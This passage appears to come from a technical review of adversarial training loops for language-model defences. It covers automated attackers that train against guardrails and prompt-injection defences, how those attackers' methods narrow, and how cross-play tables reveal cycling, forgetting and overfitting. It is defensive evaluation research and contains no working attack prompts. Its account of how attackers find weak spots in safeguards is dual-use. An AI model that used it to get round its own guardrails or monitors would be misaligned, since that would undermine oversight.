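One reply is that these defences failed because their training was too narrow, and that training on enough varied attacks would force a model to learn what attacks have in common. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They conclude from earlier work on image classifiers that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise, while generating fresh attacks during training gives real protection against the kinds of attack used.

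The strongest evidence for the reply comes from OpenAI. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an automated attacker with about as much computing as the company spends on the reinforcement learning of a main model. They then used its attacks in training GPT-5.6, and kept several kinds of material out of that training for later tests:

- the stronger half of a set of the attacker's own attacks
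- one dataset from each broad area, such as web search
- the whole area of software work by agents

GPT-5.6 withstood more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. It also withstood every attack that people wrote for a public competition in 2025, once the researchers corrected one grading error. The automated attacker succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 in the setting of that competition.

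These results are much better than those for Gemini 2.5, and the competition attacks matter most because they did not come from OpenAI's attacker. But those attacks were fixed before GPT-5.6 existed. The attacker behind the 4% figure could test and refine ideas on GPT-5.6, but it had also supplied attacks for GPT-5.6's training, and its own training had only included models up to GPT-5.5. The equivalent test in the Go experiments is to play each defender against the previous round's attacker. The Go defenders quickly learned to win more than 95% of those games at 256 visits, but the final defender still lost most of its games to the next attacker at 4,096 visits.

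Wallace and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that broad training carries over to new tasks and to some new attacks. To show that such training holds up against a fully adaptive attacker, researchers would have to freeze GPT-5.6 and train a new attacker against it, preferably one that uses different methods and had no part in the defender's training. Tseng and colleagues provide a good model for this test, since they trained two outside attackers using only the final defender.

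### Holding out whole families of attack

A team can test for overfitting before anyone trains a new attacker if it plans the test before the first round. It sorts the known attacks into families and withholds some families from the blue team until the defence is finished. The red team must not use those families in the loop either, or the defence will be trained on them.

The families should differ in what a defence would have to notice, not only in wording or subject. In the constructed example, the second program's attacks would belong to a different family from the first's, even though both have the same aim. Google DeepMind held out tools, conversations and private data for testing, but used the same attack methods in training and testing. Its researchers acknowledge that they cannot use these results to quantify any protection against other methods.

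| Attacks in the test | What a low success rate means |
|---|---|
| Saved attacks from earlier rounds | The defence has not forgotten them |
| A random sample from known families | The defence can handle new examples of methods it has met |
| Families held out from the blue team | Training carries over to at least some methods it did not cover |
| A new attacker trained on the finished defence | This attacker, with this budget, found no reliable way through |

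The false-alarm limit has to be the same in every row, or a defence could pass the held-out test simply by blocking anything unfamiliar.

The number of attack families matters more than the number of attacks, because a thousand attacks from five families provide only about five independent tests of whether the defence generalises. With five families, a team can train five versions of the defence, each with a different family left out, and report all five results. The team should pay most attention to the worst result, because a real attacker will not choose a family at random. If repeating the training is impractical, the team can hold out one or two families throughout and accept a less certain answer.

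A held-out family of attacks can provide only one valid test. Once the blue team has seen the result and fixed the weakness, the family has become part of the training data and the team needs another. Language models make held-out testing harder, because a model's general training data may describe a family of attacks that the blue team never used.

The Go results also suggest that people may group attacks too broadly. Human players see the cyclic attacks as one family, but defenders trained on some of them lost to others. A blue team that believes it has covered a family should therefore test separate variants within it.

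Held-out families are still attacks that somebody already knew, so a team that relies heavily on a defence also needs the new attacker in the last row of the table. That attacker needs substantial computing power. The attackers that beat the final Go defender used between 5% and 26% of the computing that had gone into the defender, and the one that used the least succeeded only when the defender's search was limited.

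## Keeping the attacker's methods varied

A blue team trains against the attacks the red team produces, so its defence rarely covers a wider range than those attacks do. In the example with defences D1 to D4, suppose the red team uses A1 for a share q of its attacks and splits the rest evenly between A2 and A3. The average attack success rate is then 0.7 − 0.6q against the specialist D1 and 0.25 against the generalist D4, so D4 is better when q is below 75% and D1 is better when q is above it. At q = 90%, the blue team would choose D1 and measure a success rate of 0.16, although A2 would still succeed 90% of the time.

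Trained attackers tend to drift towards lopsided mixes like this one. Attacker narrowing means that a trained attacker's repertoire shrinks to a few methods.

### Why rewarding only success narrows the attacker

Since no mixture of attacks beats the best single attack against a fixed defence, training pushes the attacker towards that one attack. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the attacker writes a group of attacks for the same task and a judge marks each one. With rᵢ = 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, attack i gets the advantage

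Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and attacks with a negative one less likely. The formula doesn't account for how the attacks differ, so training reinforces a near-copy of a successful attack as much as a new method that succeeds.

Small differences in success rate can compound as an attacker learns. Suppose an attacker starts by using two methods equally, one that succeeds 60% of the time and another that succeeds 50% of the time. In a simple model of learning, each update multiplies a method's share of the attacks by e raised to its success rate, then rescales the shares to add up to one. After 24 updates, the better method makes up 92% of the attacks, although the other still works half the time. A repair may stop that method, but the attacker then has the same incentive to concentrate on the next one.

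In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO tends to reduce the diversity of attacks when an attacker and a defender train in alternation. They rewarded the attacker both for success and for how well each prompt followed an assigned strategy. They also tried two recent techniques for keeping a model's outputs from converging, but neither solved the problem.

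### How much variety the attacker loses

In November 2026, Chris Tava of Microsoft published two studies that measured the narrowing. In the first, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava ran the same training loop three times with different random seeds. The attacker, a Qwen2.5-14B model, tried to make the defender, a Phi-4-mini model, comply with harmful requests, and was rewarded only for success. Each run had 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and one defender update per round.

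After every attacker update, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests that it had not trained on. A separate model turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. The measure, attack diversity retention (ADR), is

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

Here d_b(u) is the average distance between pairs of attacks on request b after u updates, and both sums run over the requests. An ADR of 1 means the attacks on a request are as spread out as the untrained attacker's. Tava counted a loss of diversity if the whole 95% interval for the ADR was below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective.

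| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 8 attacker updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 16 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| First-attempt success, untrained attacker | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The success rates are measured against the original, untrained defender, so they track the attacker's skill separately from the defender's repairs. A team watching only these rates would have seen the attacker steadily improve. An early diversity check would not have helped much either, because ADR rose at first in two of the runs, to 1.41 and 1.66.

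The size of the loss is less certain than it appears in the table. Tava ended training after seeing that ADR was clearly below 0.75 in all three runs, which makes the final intervals look more precise than they are. The attacks also became longer, and longer attacks are more similar by this measure even without training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final figures were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72.

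Embedding distance also differs from variety of method. Tava used an automatic labeller to sort the successful attacks into seven broad families. At the end of run 1, one family made up 79% of them. In run 3, the largest made up only 32% and three others had sizeable shares, but the ADR was about the same. Someone counting only families would therefore have missed much of the narrowing in run 3, where attacks on the same request had become more alike in other ways.

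### Where the narrowing comes from

The follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compares three versions of the loop. One updates the defender as before, one keeps it frozen, and one updates it but halves the attacker's learning rate.

| | Updated defender | Frozen defender | Updated defender, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 attacker updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
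| ADR after 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success rate after 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Success rate after 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker's methods narrowed sooner when the defender was frozen than when it was repaired, although one might expect repairs to cause narrowing by leaving fewer methods that work. By the end, the methods were almost equally varied in the two versions. Repairs therefore seem to delay narrowing, perhaps because they keep changing which attacks work. The attacker facing the frozen defender had also become more successful by update 12, but that does not seem to explain the difference in variety. When Tava compared checkpoints with success rates between 40% and 50%, the average ADR was 0.68 with the frozen defender and 0.93 with the updated one.

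The main weakness of this comparison is that each version ran only once. The first two had identical settings until the first defender update, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16 at that point. The 0.891 also looks unusually high, since the three runs of the first study had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 updates. The frozen version is below all four, but the gap is 0.27 when measured from their average, rather than 0.40 when measured from the 0.891 run alone. The comparison is fairly strong evidence that narrowing can happen without the defender's repairs, but it doesn't reliably show how long those repairs delay it.

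Tava favors the explanation that some attacks have a lasting advantage and that rewarding only success amplifies it. Several findings are consistent with this. In all 72 attacker updates in the first study, the successful attacks were more similar to each other than the attacks as a whole were. In the follow-up, attacks that resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others, even when the defender was frozen. When the defender was updated too, more than 80% of the attacks began with the same four words by the last four attacker updates.

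It is still unproven that an update makes successful attacks more likely. Tava did not measure this or test a different reward. In the first study, attack families that were over-represented among the successes did not reliably become more common at the next update. The correlations in the three runs were 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01.

The other possible explanations have less support. Each update used a random sample of the attacks, but the samples were as diverse as the full sets. A few updates were extremely large, but the version with half the learning rate made only small updates for most of its run and still lost 30% of its spread. Adjusting for length raised the final ADRs by only 0.05 to 0.14.

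### Paying the attacker for coverage

A test of the amplifying step needs a loop that rewards variety as well as success. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, built one, also in November 2026. They divide attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 categories of harm, such as privacy or violent crime, and 10 styles of attack. If p_b is the share of attacks in cell b, the attacker has narrowed when

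H(p) / log 120 < τ, where H(p) = −Σ p_b log p_b

H is the entropy of the distribution, and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The ratio is 0 if every attack is in one cell and 1 if the attacks are spread evenly.

The attacker states the cell of each attack it writes. Besides its reward for success, it earns a coverage reward:

coverage reward = (rise in entropy from adding this attack) / (largest rise that any cell would give)

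The coverage reward for a new attack is the rise it causes in the archive's entropy, divided by the largest rise a single attack could cause. If the result is negative, the reward is zero. Suppose an archive has three cells containing six, three and one attacks. A new attack earns 1 in the emptiest cell, 0.19 in the middle one and nothing in the fullest. Each new attack changes the entropy less as the archive grows, and dividing by the largest possible rise keeps the reward from shrinking too. Attacks that fail earn half the coverage reward.

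DACE keeps a replay pool of up to 4,000 successful attacks for the defender to keep practising against. Each attack has a count of successes s and failures f, and a new one starts with s = 1 and f = 0. DACE treats each replay as a Bernoulli (yes-or-no) trial and models the attack's success rate with a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, whose mean is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f), so a new attack starts at 2/3. Both counts shrink by 10% every round, because old results are less informative about a defender that has since changed.

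DACE chooses attacks for replay by drawing a random number from each attack's distribution. It takes the 32 attacks with the highest numbers and adds 64 fresh ones. Attacks that keep succeeding are usually selected. Those with few trials are sometimes selected too, because their distributions are wide, so DACE replays them against the defender before discarding them. DACE removes an attack only if the attack's estimated success rate is below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than two, so a single lucky refusal doesn't remove it.

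Yu and colleagues removed each part in turn. Without the coverage reward, the archive never filled more than about 35% of the cells and ended with an entropy ratio of 0.52. With the reward, it filled all of them and the ratio was 0.90. Removing the replay pool barely affected coverage but caused forgetting: attacks from around step 100 succeeded 24% of the time against the final defender, compared with 7% in the full system. These are single runs, but they support Tava's suspicion that the reward matters. Adding the grid without the coverage reward barely changed the attack success rate against the resulting defender, which was 19.3% with the grid and 19.8% without it.

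The evidence that a more varied attacker produces a better defence is mixed. On a benchmark of fixed attacks, the attack success rate was 6.8% against DACE's defender and 19.8% against the defender from MAGIC, an earlier training loop from several of the same researchers that has neither a coverage reward nor a replay pool. But the judge that scored this test had also supplied the training reward. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rates were almost equal, at 25.7% for DACE and 26.2% for MAGIC, though a large gap remained with a third judge.

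Tests with five automated attack methods that neither loop had trained on are more convincing. With GPT-4o as the judge, DACE did better than MAGIC against every method on all three models tested. With plain harmful requests included, its average advantage was between 4 and 11 percentage points. The strongest method still succeeded 43% of the time against one of DACE's defenders.

### An attacker that got worse

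Yu and colleagues also tested the attackers from both loops on four models that neither had trained against. The table gives the average success rate on those four models and the rates against each loop's own defender.

| Attacker | Four unseen defenders | MAGIC's defender | DACE's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.46% | 10.50% | 10.33% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.88% | 7.67% | 4.00% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.33% | 3.83% | 3.67% |
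| DACE, step 150 | 63.46% | 15.00% | 4.50% |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.71% | 16.33% | 5.33% |

MAGIC's attacker ended up worse than the untrained model on all four unseen defenders, while DACE's kept improving. However, the comparison is less fair than it looks. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) lists an early stop at step 200 in its training settings, so step 300 is past its stopping point. Its published attacker scores also match those Yu and colleagues give for a version without the initial warm-up training, although MAGIC's procedure includes a warm-up. All the results in the table come from single runs.

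Narrowing may also not be the full explanation. In the last 15 training steps, MAGIC's attacks covered 46% of the cells and DACE's covered 88%, but their entropy ratios were nearly equal, at 0.71 and 0.72. DACE's additional cells must have held few attacks, and the entropy test would barely have distinguished the two attackers. Another possibility is that MAGIC's attacker succeeded so rarely against its own defender that many groups contained only failures, which give GRPO almost nothing to learn from.

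DACE's defender seems to have learned to recognise its own training partner, a form of overfitting that wide coverage did not prevent. The untrained attacker succeeded against it about twice as often as DACE's trained attacker did, although the trained attacker's average success rate against the four unseen defenders was about twice the untrained attacker's. Yu and colleagues take the trained attacker's low rate as evidence of a strong defence, which is partly right, since 10.33% is well below the untrained attacker's average against those four.

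### Four remedies and how they fail

**Novelty rewards** give an attacker a higher score for attacks that differ from its earlier ones. The attacker can earn them by rewording an old method. In Tava's follow-up, attacks on the same request shared so few three-word phrases that a measure of this overlap hardly changed in training, even as ADR fell by almost half. A reward for new phrases would have been near its maximum for that attacker. Embedding distance is harder to game but still varies with length and subject. A novelty reward should also depend on success, or the attacker can earn it with attacks that never work.

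**Coverage grids** reward an attack for its method instead of its wording, but an attacker that labels its own attacks can write its usual attack and label it as belonging to an empty cell. Yu and colleagues checked for this by having an independent classifier label 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training. The classifier agreed with the attacker's label 94% to 96% of the time, and the mislabelled attacks earned no more coverage reward than the others.

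The grid counts subjects as well as methods, so an attacker with a single style can fill 12 cells by changing the type of harm, which gives an entropy ratio of log 12 / log 120 = 0.52. A team that wants varied methods should also calculate the entropy over the ten styles alone. The attacker can still use methods that are missing from the grid, but it earns no coverage reward for them, so the grid only encourages variety among the methods people thought to list.

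Several attackers from different starting points can cover a wider range of methods than one, though the evidence is indirect. In the Go experiments, two attackers from other starting points beat the final defender when its search was limited. Tava's three runs ended with different mixes of methods, but the same family of methods was the most common in all three, so changing only the random seed may produce several attackers that all use the same family most often. Different base models or different warm-up data should work better. The team should measure how much the attackers' methods differ from one another as well as how varied each attacker's methods are.

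**Restarts** return the attacker to an earlier state every few rounds. The untrained attacker's attacks are more varied, and in the MAGIC comparison they were also more successful than those of the attacker at step 300. A restart immediately raises the diversity score, but the increase means little at first because most of the varied attacks fail. The attacker may then settle on the same method as before. Neither Tava nor Yu and colleagues tested restarts.

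A coverage reward has the most direct evidence of the four remedies, although that evidence comes from one research group. Adding a second attacker built on a different model is a sensible precaution because the two remedies fail in different ways.

### A check for every round

The red team can run a short test after each attacker update, with the same tasks, number of attacks and sampling settings every time. Tava's 208 attacks per checkpoint are a reasonable size. The team should record:

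- the attacker's success rate against the current defence
- its success rate against two or three reference defences, which stay frozen and never take part in training
- its ADR, and the share of its successful attacks that use the most common method, according to a labeller that plays no part in the reward
- the untrained attacker's success rate against the current defence

If the success rate against the current defence falls, the other figures help to explain why:

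| Success against reference defences | Variety of attacks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady or rising | Steady | The defence has improved against this range of methods |
| Steady or rising | Falling | The defence may have learned only the few methods still in use |
| Falling | Steady or falling | The attacker has become weaker |

A falling success rate against the frozen reference defences is the clearest sign that the attacker has become weaker, because those defences have not changed. A drop against only one of them could mislead, since an attacker that adapts to the current defence may do somewhat worse against others. A second test is to run the untrained attacker against the current defence. If it succeeds more often than the trained attacker, the trained attacker's success rate understates the risk.

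MAGIC's attacker at step 300 fails both tests. Since step 150, its success rate had halved against MAGIC's own defender and fallen by two thirds against the unseen defenders. The untrained attacker did almost three times as well as this one against MAGIC's defender. The drop against MAGIC's own defender could, by itself, be mistaken for a stronger defence. Wen and colleagues interpret a levelling-off in their results as a sign that the game was approaching equilibrium, but an attacker that has stopped improving can produce the same pattern.

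Single ADR readings are noisy. In one of Tava's runs, ADR rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again, so a team should look for a trend over at least three checkpoints. If the attacker has weakened, the team should go back to an earlier, stronger attacker before training the defender again.

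## Testing every attacker against every defender

The red team can measure its attacks against a few frozen reference defences. A cross-play table extends this to the whole history of the loop by listing the success rate of every saved attacker against every saved defender. Cycling, forgetting and a weakening attacker each produce a different pattern in the table, and so does overfitting once the team adds some held-out attackers.

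### Building the table

At the end of each round, each team saves a copy of its current version. The evaluators then run every attacker against every defender, with the same tasks, number of attempts and false-alarm limit for each pairing. They record the attack success rates in a table with attackers in rows and defenders in columns, both in round order. Because each row has a single attacker and each column a single defender, a rate that falls along a row means that the defence has improved, and a rate that rises down a column means that the attack has improved.

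The evaluators can either replay an attacker's stored attacks or have the saved attacker write new ones for each defender. Replaying takes less compute and is the natural way to test whether a defender has forgotten how to stop earlier attacks. Comparing the strength of two attackers requires new attacks, because each stored attack was written for one defender. A table that mixes the two methods is hard to interpret.

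With n rounds there are n² pairings, so 12 rounds at 200 attempts per pairing require 28,800 attempts. A team can spread out the work by filling in the table after each round, since round n adds only 2n − 1 pairings. It can also test only some of the versions. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ran five attackers against three defenders on 350 cases per pairing, or 5,250 runs. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) evolved simulated predator and prey robots for 150,000 generations and compared only every 10,000th generation.

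Saving rounds at regular intervals can hide a cycle. A team that saved every third round of the running example would get the same specialist each time, and the loop would seem to have settled. It is safer to space the saved rounds unevenly and include a few consecutive ones.

### The pattern a cycle leaves

In the running example, the loop that starts from D1 produces this table over four rounds:

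| | Round 1: D2 | Round 2: D3 | Round 3: D1 | Round 4: D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: A2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Round 2: A3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Round 3: A1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Round 4: A2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The entries on the diagonal from top left to bottom right are the success rates of each round's latest pair after the repair, and they are always 0.1. The entries just below the diagonal are each new attacker's success rate before the repair, and they are always 0.9. A loop normally measures only these two sets of entries, so the cycle is visible only in the rest of the table. In the first row, A2's success rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.9 as the blue team moves on to other attacks, then returns to 0.1 when the team rediscovers D2.

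The forgetting statistic is the average rise in an old attack's success rate between an earlier and a later defender. Yu and colleagues write it as

F(t₀, t) = average over x of [ASRₜ(x) − ASRₜ₀(x)]

where ASRₜ(x) is the success rate of attack x against the defender at time t. They take the average over the attacks that succeeded against the defender at t₀.

That choice of starting point can hide forgetting. A2 first succeeded against D1, at a rate of 0.9. Measured from D1, F is −0.8, −0.4, 0 and −0.8 over the four rounds, so it is never positive, even though the blue team learned to stop A2 and then lost the ability. Measured from D2, the defender that had just learned to stop A2, F is 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 0. A team should therefore measure F from the defender that has just learned to stop the attack.

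An evaluation should report the largest rise as well as the average. In round 4, the three earlier attackers' success rates have risen by 0, 0.8 and 0.4 since the defender was repaired against each one. The average rise is 0.4, but A3 now succeeds nine times in ten.

A rise alone shows that the defence has forgotten something. Evidence of cycling requires the rate to fall again later, as A2's does.

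### Three other patterns

In the next three constructed tables, the latest pair's success rate is 0.4, then 0.3, then 0.2. The last row of each gives the average for a set of held-out attackers. The first table represents steady progress:

| | Round 1 defender | Round 2 defender | Round 3 defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 attacker | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Round 2 attacker | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Round 3 attacker | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
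| Held-out attackers | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Rates fall along every row and rise down the columns of saved attackers, so both sides are improving. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also found that later versions of the automated attacker did better against nearly all the saved defenders.

The second table represents overfitting:

| | Round 1 defender | Round 2 defender | Round 3 defender |
|---|---|---|---|
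| Round 1 attacker | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Round 2 attacker | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Round 3 attacker | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Held-out attackers | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Only the last row differs from the first table. The entries below the diagonal partly test generalisation, because they pair defenders with attackers from later rounds. Here the round 2 defender does better than the round 1 defender against the round 3 attacker, which neither had faced. But attackers from one loop tend to behave similarly, so the defence can improve against all of them and still fail against attackers from outside the loop.

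A second run of the loop can supply outside attackers. *Peer Pressure* (2026) takes a defender that looks for vulnerable code and tests it on scenarios from an attacker trained in a separate run. The defender scored 62.3% in balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to vulnerable and safe code. A simpler baseline scored 59.3%, but on a different test set, so the gap can't be interpreted, as the paper rightly notes. For scores to be comparable, every defender in the table should face the same held-out attacks.

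The third table represents a weakened attacker:

| | Round 1 defender | Round 2 defender | Round 3 defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 attacker | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Round 2 attacker | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Round 3 attacker | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Held-out attackers | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.65 |

The rates barely change along each row, but they drop from one saved attacker to the next down each column. The defence has hardly improved, and the latest pair's rate has halved mainly because the attacker got worse.

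*CHASE* (2026) may be a real case of an attacker getting weaker over successive rounds. The gain from each round of hardening shrank from 23 to 10 percentage points, which *CHASE* interprets as a sign that the game was converging. But over three iterations, the average convincingness of the attacker's successful attacks also fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. *CHASE* attributes this drop to the stronger defence, but a weaker attacker could explain both the drop and the smaller gains. Running the third attacker against the first defender would help distinguish these explanations. If its attacks were still weak there, the attacker itself had deteriorated.

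### What a single rating hides

A rating summarises each strategy in one number, which ranks the strategies even when no order exists. In the first three rounds of the cycling table, every attack and every defence averages 0.5. A rating based on those averages would be the same for them all and would predict a success rate of 0.5 for each pairing, although six of the nine entries are 0.1 or 0.9.

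Adding round 4 produces a false ranking. D2 now has the best average of the three defences, at 0.4 compared with 0.5 for D3 and 0.6 for D1, but only because A2, the attack it was built for, appears twice. This can easily happen in practice because loops often save near-copies.

Elo ratings have the same weakness. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proved that the ratings stop changing once each player's predicted total wins match its actual total, so very different tables of results can yield identical ratings. They also compared Elo's predictions with results from three Go programs. The first beat the second in 70% of games, the second beat the third in every game, and the third beat the first in 60%. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

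Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *VGC-Bench*, found a similar cycle among 11 agents that play competitive Pokémon, with 100 games per pair:

| Pairing | Games won | Elo ratings |
|---|---|---|
| FP against BCFP | 83–17 | 1717 and 1768 |
| BCFP against DO | 83–17 | 1768 and 1573 |
| DO against FP | 62–38 | 1573 and 1717 |

The letters refer to the agents' training methods. BCFP has the highest rating of the 11 agents but loses heavily to FP. Someone choosing an agent by rating alone would miss that weakness.

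### Measuring the cyclic share

A better summary comes from splitting the table into average strengths and the interaction they leave unexplained. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues split tables of agents and tasks in an equivalent way. The cyclic share is then

cyclic share = sum of squared interactions / sum of squared differences from the overall average

The cyclic share is 100% for the first three rounds of the running example, because the averages explain nothing. It falls to 87% with all four rounds included, because the repeated strategies create false differences in strength. It is 4% for the nine entries of saved attackers in the steady-progress table.

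A high share does not prove a cycle, as the games of Bertrand and colleagues showed. Some interaction also arises because success rates cannot go below zero, so a strong defence that pushes every attack's rate towards zero also shrinks the differences between attacks. For tables of win rates, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues reduce this problem by converting each rate p to log(p/(1 − p)) before splitting the table. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 need a small adjustment first.

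### Telling a cycle from noise

Random variation adds to the interaction too. If every pairing has m attempts, a table with R rows and C columns gains on average

(R − 1)(C − 1) × average of p(1 − p)/m

in its sum of squared interactions. At 50 attempts per pairing, this comes to 0.015 for the steady-progress table, more than the 0.013 that is really there, and the measured share would be about 7% instead of 4%. A team should subtract the expected noise before reporting the share.

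Each change in success rate should have a confidence interval. A success rate near 0.5 from 100 attempts has a 95% interval of about ±0.1, and the interval for the difference between two such rates is about ±0.14. About 200 attempts per pairing give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2. Repeated attempts on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so 200 attempts on 20 tasks provide much less information than 200 attempts on 200 tasks.

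A cycle among players of one game needs convincing evidence for every link. The weakest link in the Pokémon cycle is the 62–38 result, with an interval of about 52% to 71%. The interval excludes an even match, but 11 agents form 55 pairs, and if all of them were evenly matched, about one pair would give a result this lopsided by chance. In an attack-defence table, the old attack's rise and later fall should both be larger than noise could explain. A large table can also show such a pattern by chance, so the team should rerun the suspicious pairings with new attempts before concluding that the loop is cycling.

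These intervals apply only to the versions in the table. To find out whether a training method tends to cycle, a team has to repeat the whole loop.

### Older practice in artificial evolution

Researchers who evolve competing robots and programs have used such tables since the 1990s. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed plotting the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of all earlier generations, with a shade of grey for each result. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) explains that a smooth gradient in these plots means steady progress and diagonal bands mean regular cycling. The cycling table above has such bands because the entries along each diagonal are equal.

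Real plots are rarely so clear. Of 22 published examples that Cartlidge and Bullock found, eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten had an irregular tartan pattern of lines and rectangles. None had regular bands. They evolved players of rock-paper-scissors and showed that the tartan pattern can come from irregular cycling or from random drift. A team should therefore consider cycling even when its plot has no regular bands. The difference between irregular cycling and drift matters less to a blue team than to a biologist, because old attacks start working again in either case.

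These plots cover only half the table, because they leave out future opponents. Simione and Nolfi filled in both halves, a method known as a master tournament, and distinguished three kinds of progress: local progress against current opponents, historical progress against earlier ones, and global progress against all possible ones. In their main experiment, predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against prey from the same generation and 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Scores against current opponents had barely shown this improvement, because the prey had improved too.

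Simione and Nolfi ran each of their algorithms five times and used t-tests to separate progress from chance. They found no evidence of historical or global progress with an ordinary algorithm, which evaluated every robot against all its current opponents. Five runs is a small sample, but it was enough to detect both kinds of progress with an algorithm that discarded changes that helped against only some of the current opponents.

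### Tables from two guardrail loops

A guardrail is a separate filter that blocks harmful requests or actions. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) strengthened one over four rounds. An automated attacker made up to 30 attempts per request to get harmful answers from a weakly protected language model. A second model then used the successful attacks to add rules to the guardrail. The researchers also checked the guardrail on harmless requests.

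The share of requests on which the attacker failed rose from 0% to 45% by the last round, and its successful attacks took an average of 11.09 attempts, up from 1.50. Only the rules changed between rounds, not either side's models, so a weaker attacker is unlikely to explain these increases. The paper defines each round's figure as a measure of the previous round's guardrail, so the 45% applies to the third version, and the loop never tested the fourth against new attacks.

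To check for forgetting, Huang and colleagues replayed each round's successful attacks against that round's guardrail and all later ones, which fills 10 of the 16 entries in a four-round table. Later versions stopped more of the attacks from every round, and false alarms stayed rare. This is good evidence that the guardrail kept its earlier defenses, but the method added new rules to the old ones, which made forgetting unlikely from the start. The replayed attacks had also all succeeded at least once, perhaps partly by luck, so some would probably have failed on a second try even against an unchanged guardrail.

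Four rounds are too few to rule out cycling. A three-round cycle like the one in the example returns to its first defence only in round 4, and a longer cycle would not have returned to it by then. The paper also gives no confidence intervals. Running the fourth round's attacks against the earlier guardrails would show whether those attacks were stronger in general or only suited to the latest guardrails.

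In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied a guardrail that checks an AI agent's actions. They updated the attacker and the guardrail four times each, then tested every saved attacker against every saved guardrail on the 65 pairs of harmless and harmful tasks used for training. The average attack success rate was 51.0% against the starting guardrail, 36.5% after its first update and 32.7% after its second. After that it stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. With no attacker present, the guardrails let the agent finish between 81.5% and 85.6% of harmless tasks, so the gains did not come from blocking more actions indiscriminately.

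The latest attacker was not always the strongest. The third attacker was strongest against the starting guardrail and the first two repaired versions, the second was strongest against the third repair, and the fourth was strongest only against the fourth repair. But with 65 pairs, a success rate near 36% has an interval of about ±12 points, so some of this order may be due to chance.

Man and colleagues deployed the guardrail from the second repair, which had the lowest average and the lowest worst case, at 35.9%. Its differences from the two later versions are within the noise, so the table can't establish that it was better. The table does show that two more rounds of training brought no measurable gain, which the team could not have learned by testing only the latest attacker against the latest defender.

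## Estimating what a new attacker could gain

A cross-play table includes only existing attackers, so it may miss a defence's worst case. The most direct way to estimate that worst case is to train a new attacker against the finished defence and measure how well it does.

### Exploitability of a defence and of a pair

The exploitability of a defence x is its worst-case attack success rate minus the value of the game:

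exploitability of x = (max over y of u(y, x)) − v

In the running example, v is 0.25 if the blue team knows D4 and 0.5 if it does not.

| Defence | Worst-case success rate | Exploitability with D4 known | Exploitability with D4 unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| Even mixture of D1, D2 and D3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D4 | 0.25 | 0 | – |

D1's exploitability rises from 0.4 to 0.65 when the blue team finds D4, although D1 has not changed. For a real safeguard, the value is usually unknown because it depends on attacks and defences that nobody has found. A team should therefore report the worst-case success rate it found without subtracting the value. This does not affect comparisons between defences, because the same value would be subtracted from each rate.

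The equivalent measure for an attack and a defence together is the duality gap:

gap(y, x) = (max over y′ of u(y′, x)) − (min over x′ of u(y, x′))

The first term is the most that any attacker could get against the current defence, and the second is the least that the current attack could get against any defender. The game's value, v, lies between them, and the gap is zero only at an equilibrium. The cycling loop ends its first round with A2 and D2, for which the gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Of this, 0.65 is D2's exploitability, and the other 0.15 is the difference between v and A2's guaranteed rate of 0.1. The gap is the same in every later round, so a team tracking it would have seen that the loop was making no progress. A team can calculate the gap without knowing v, but needs a best response for each side.

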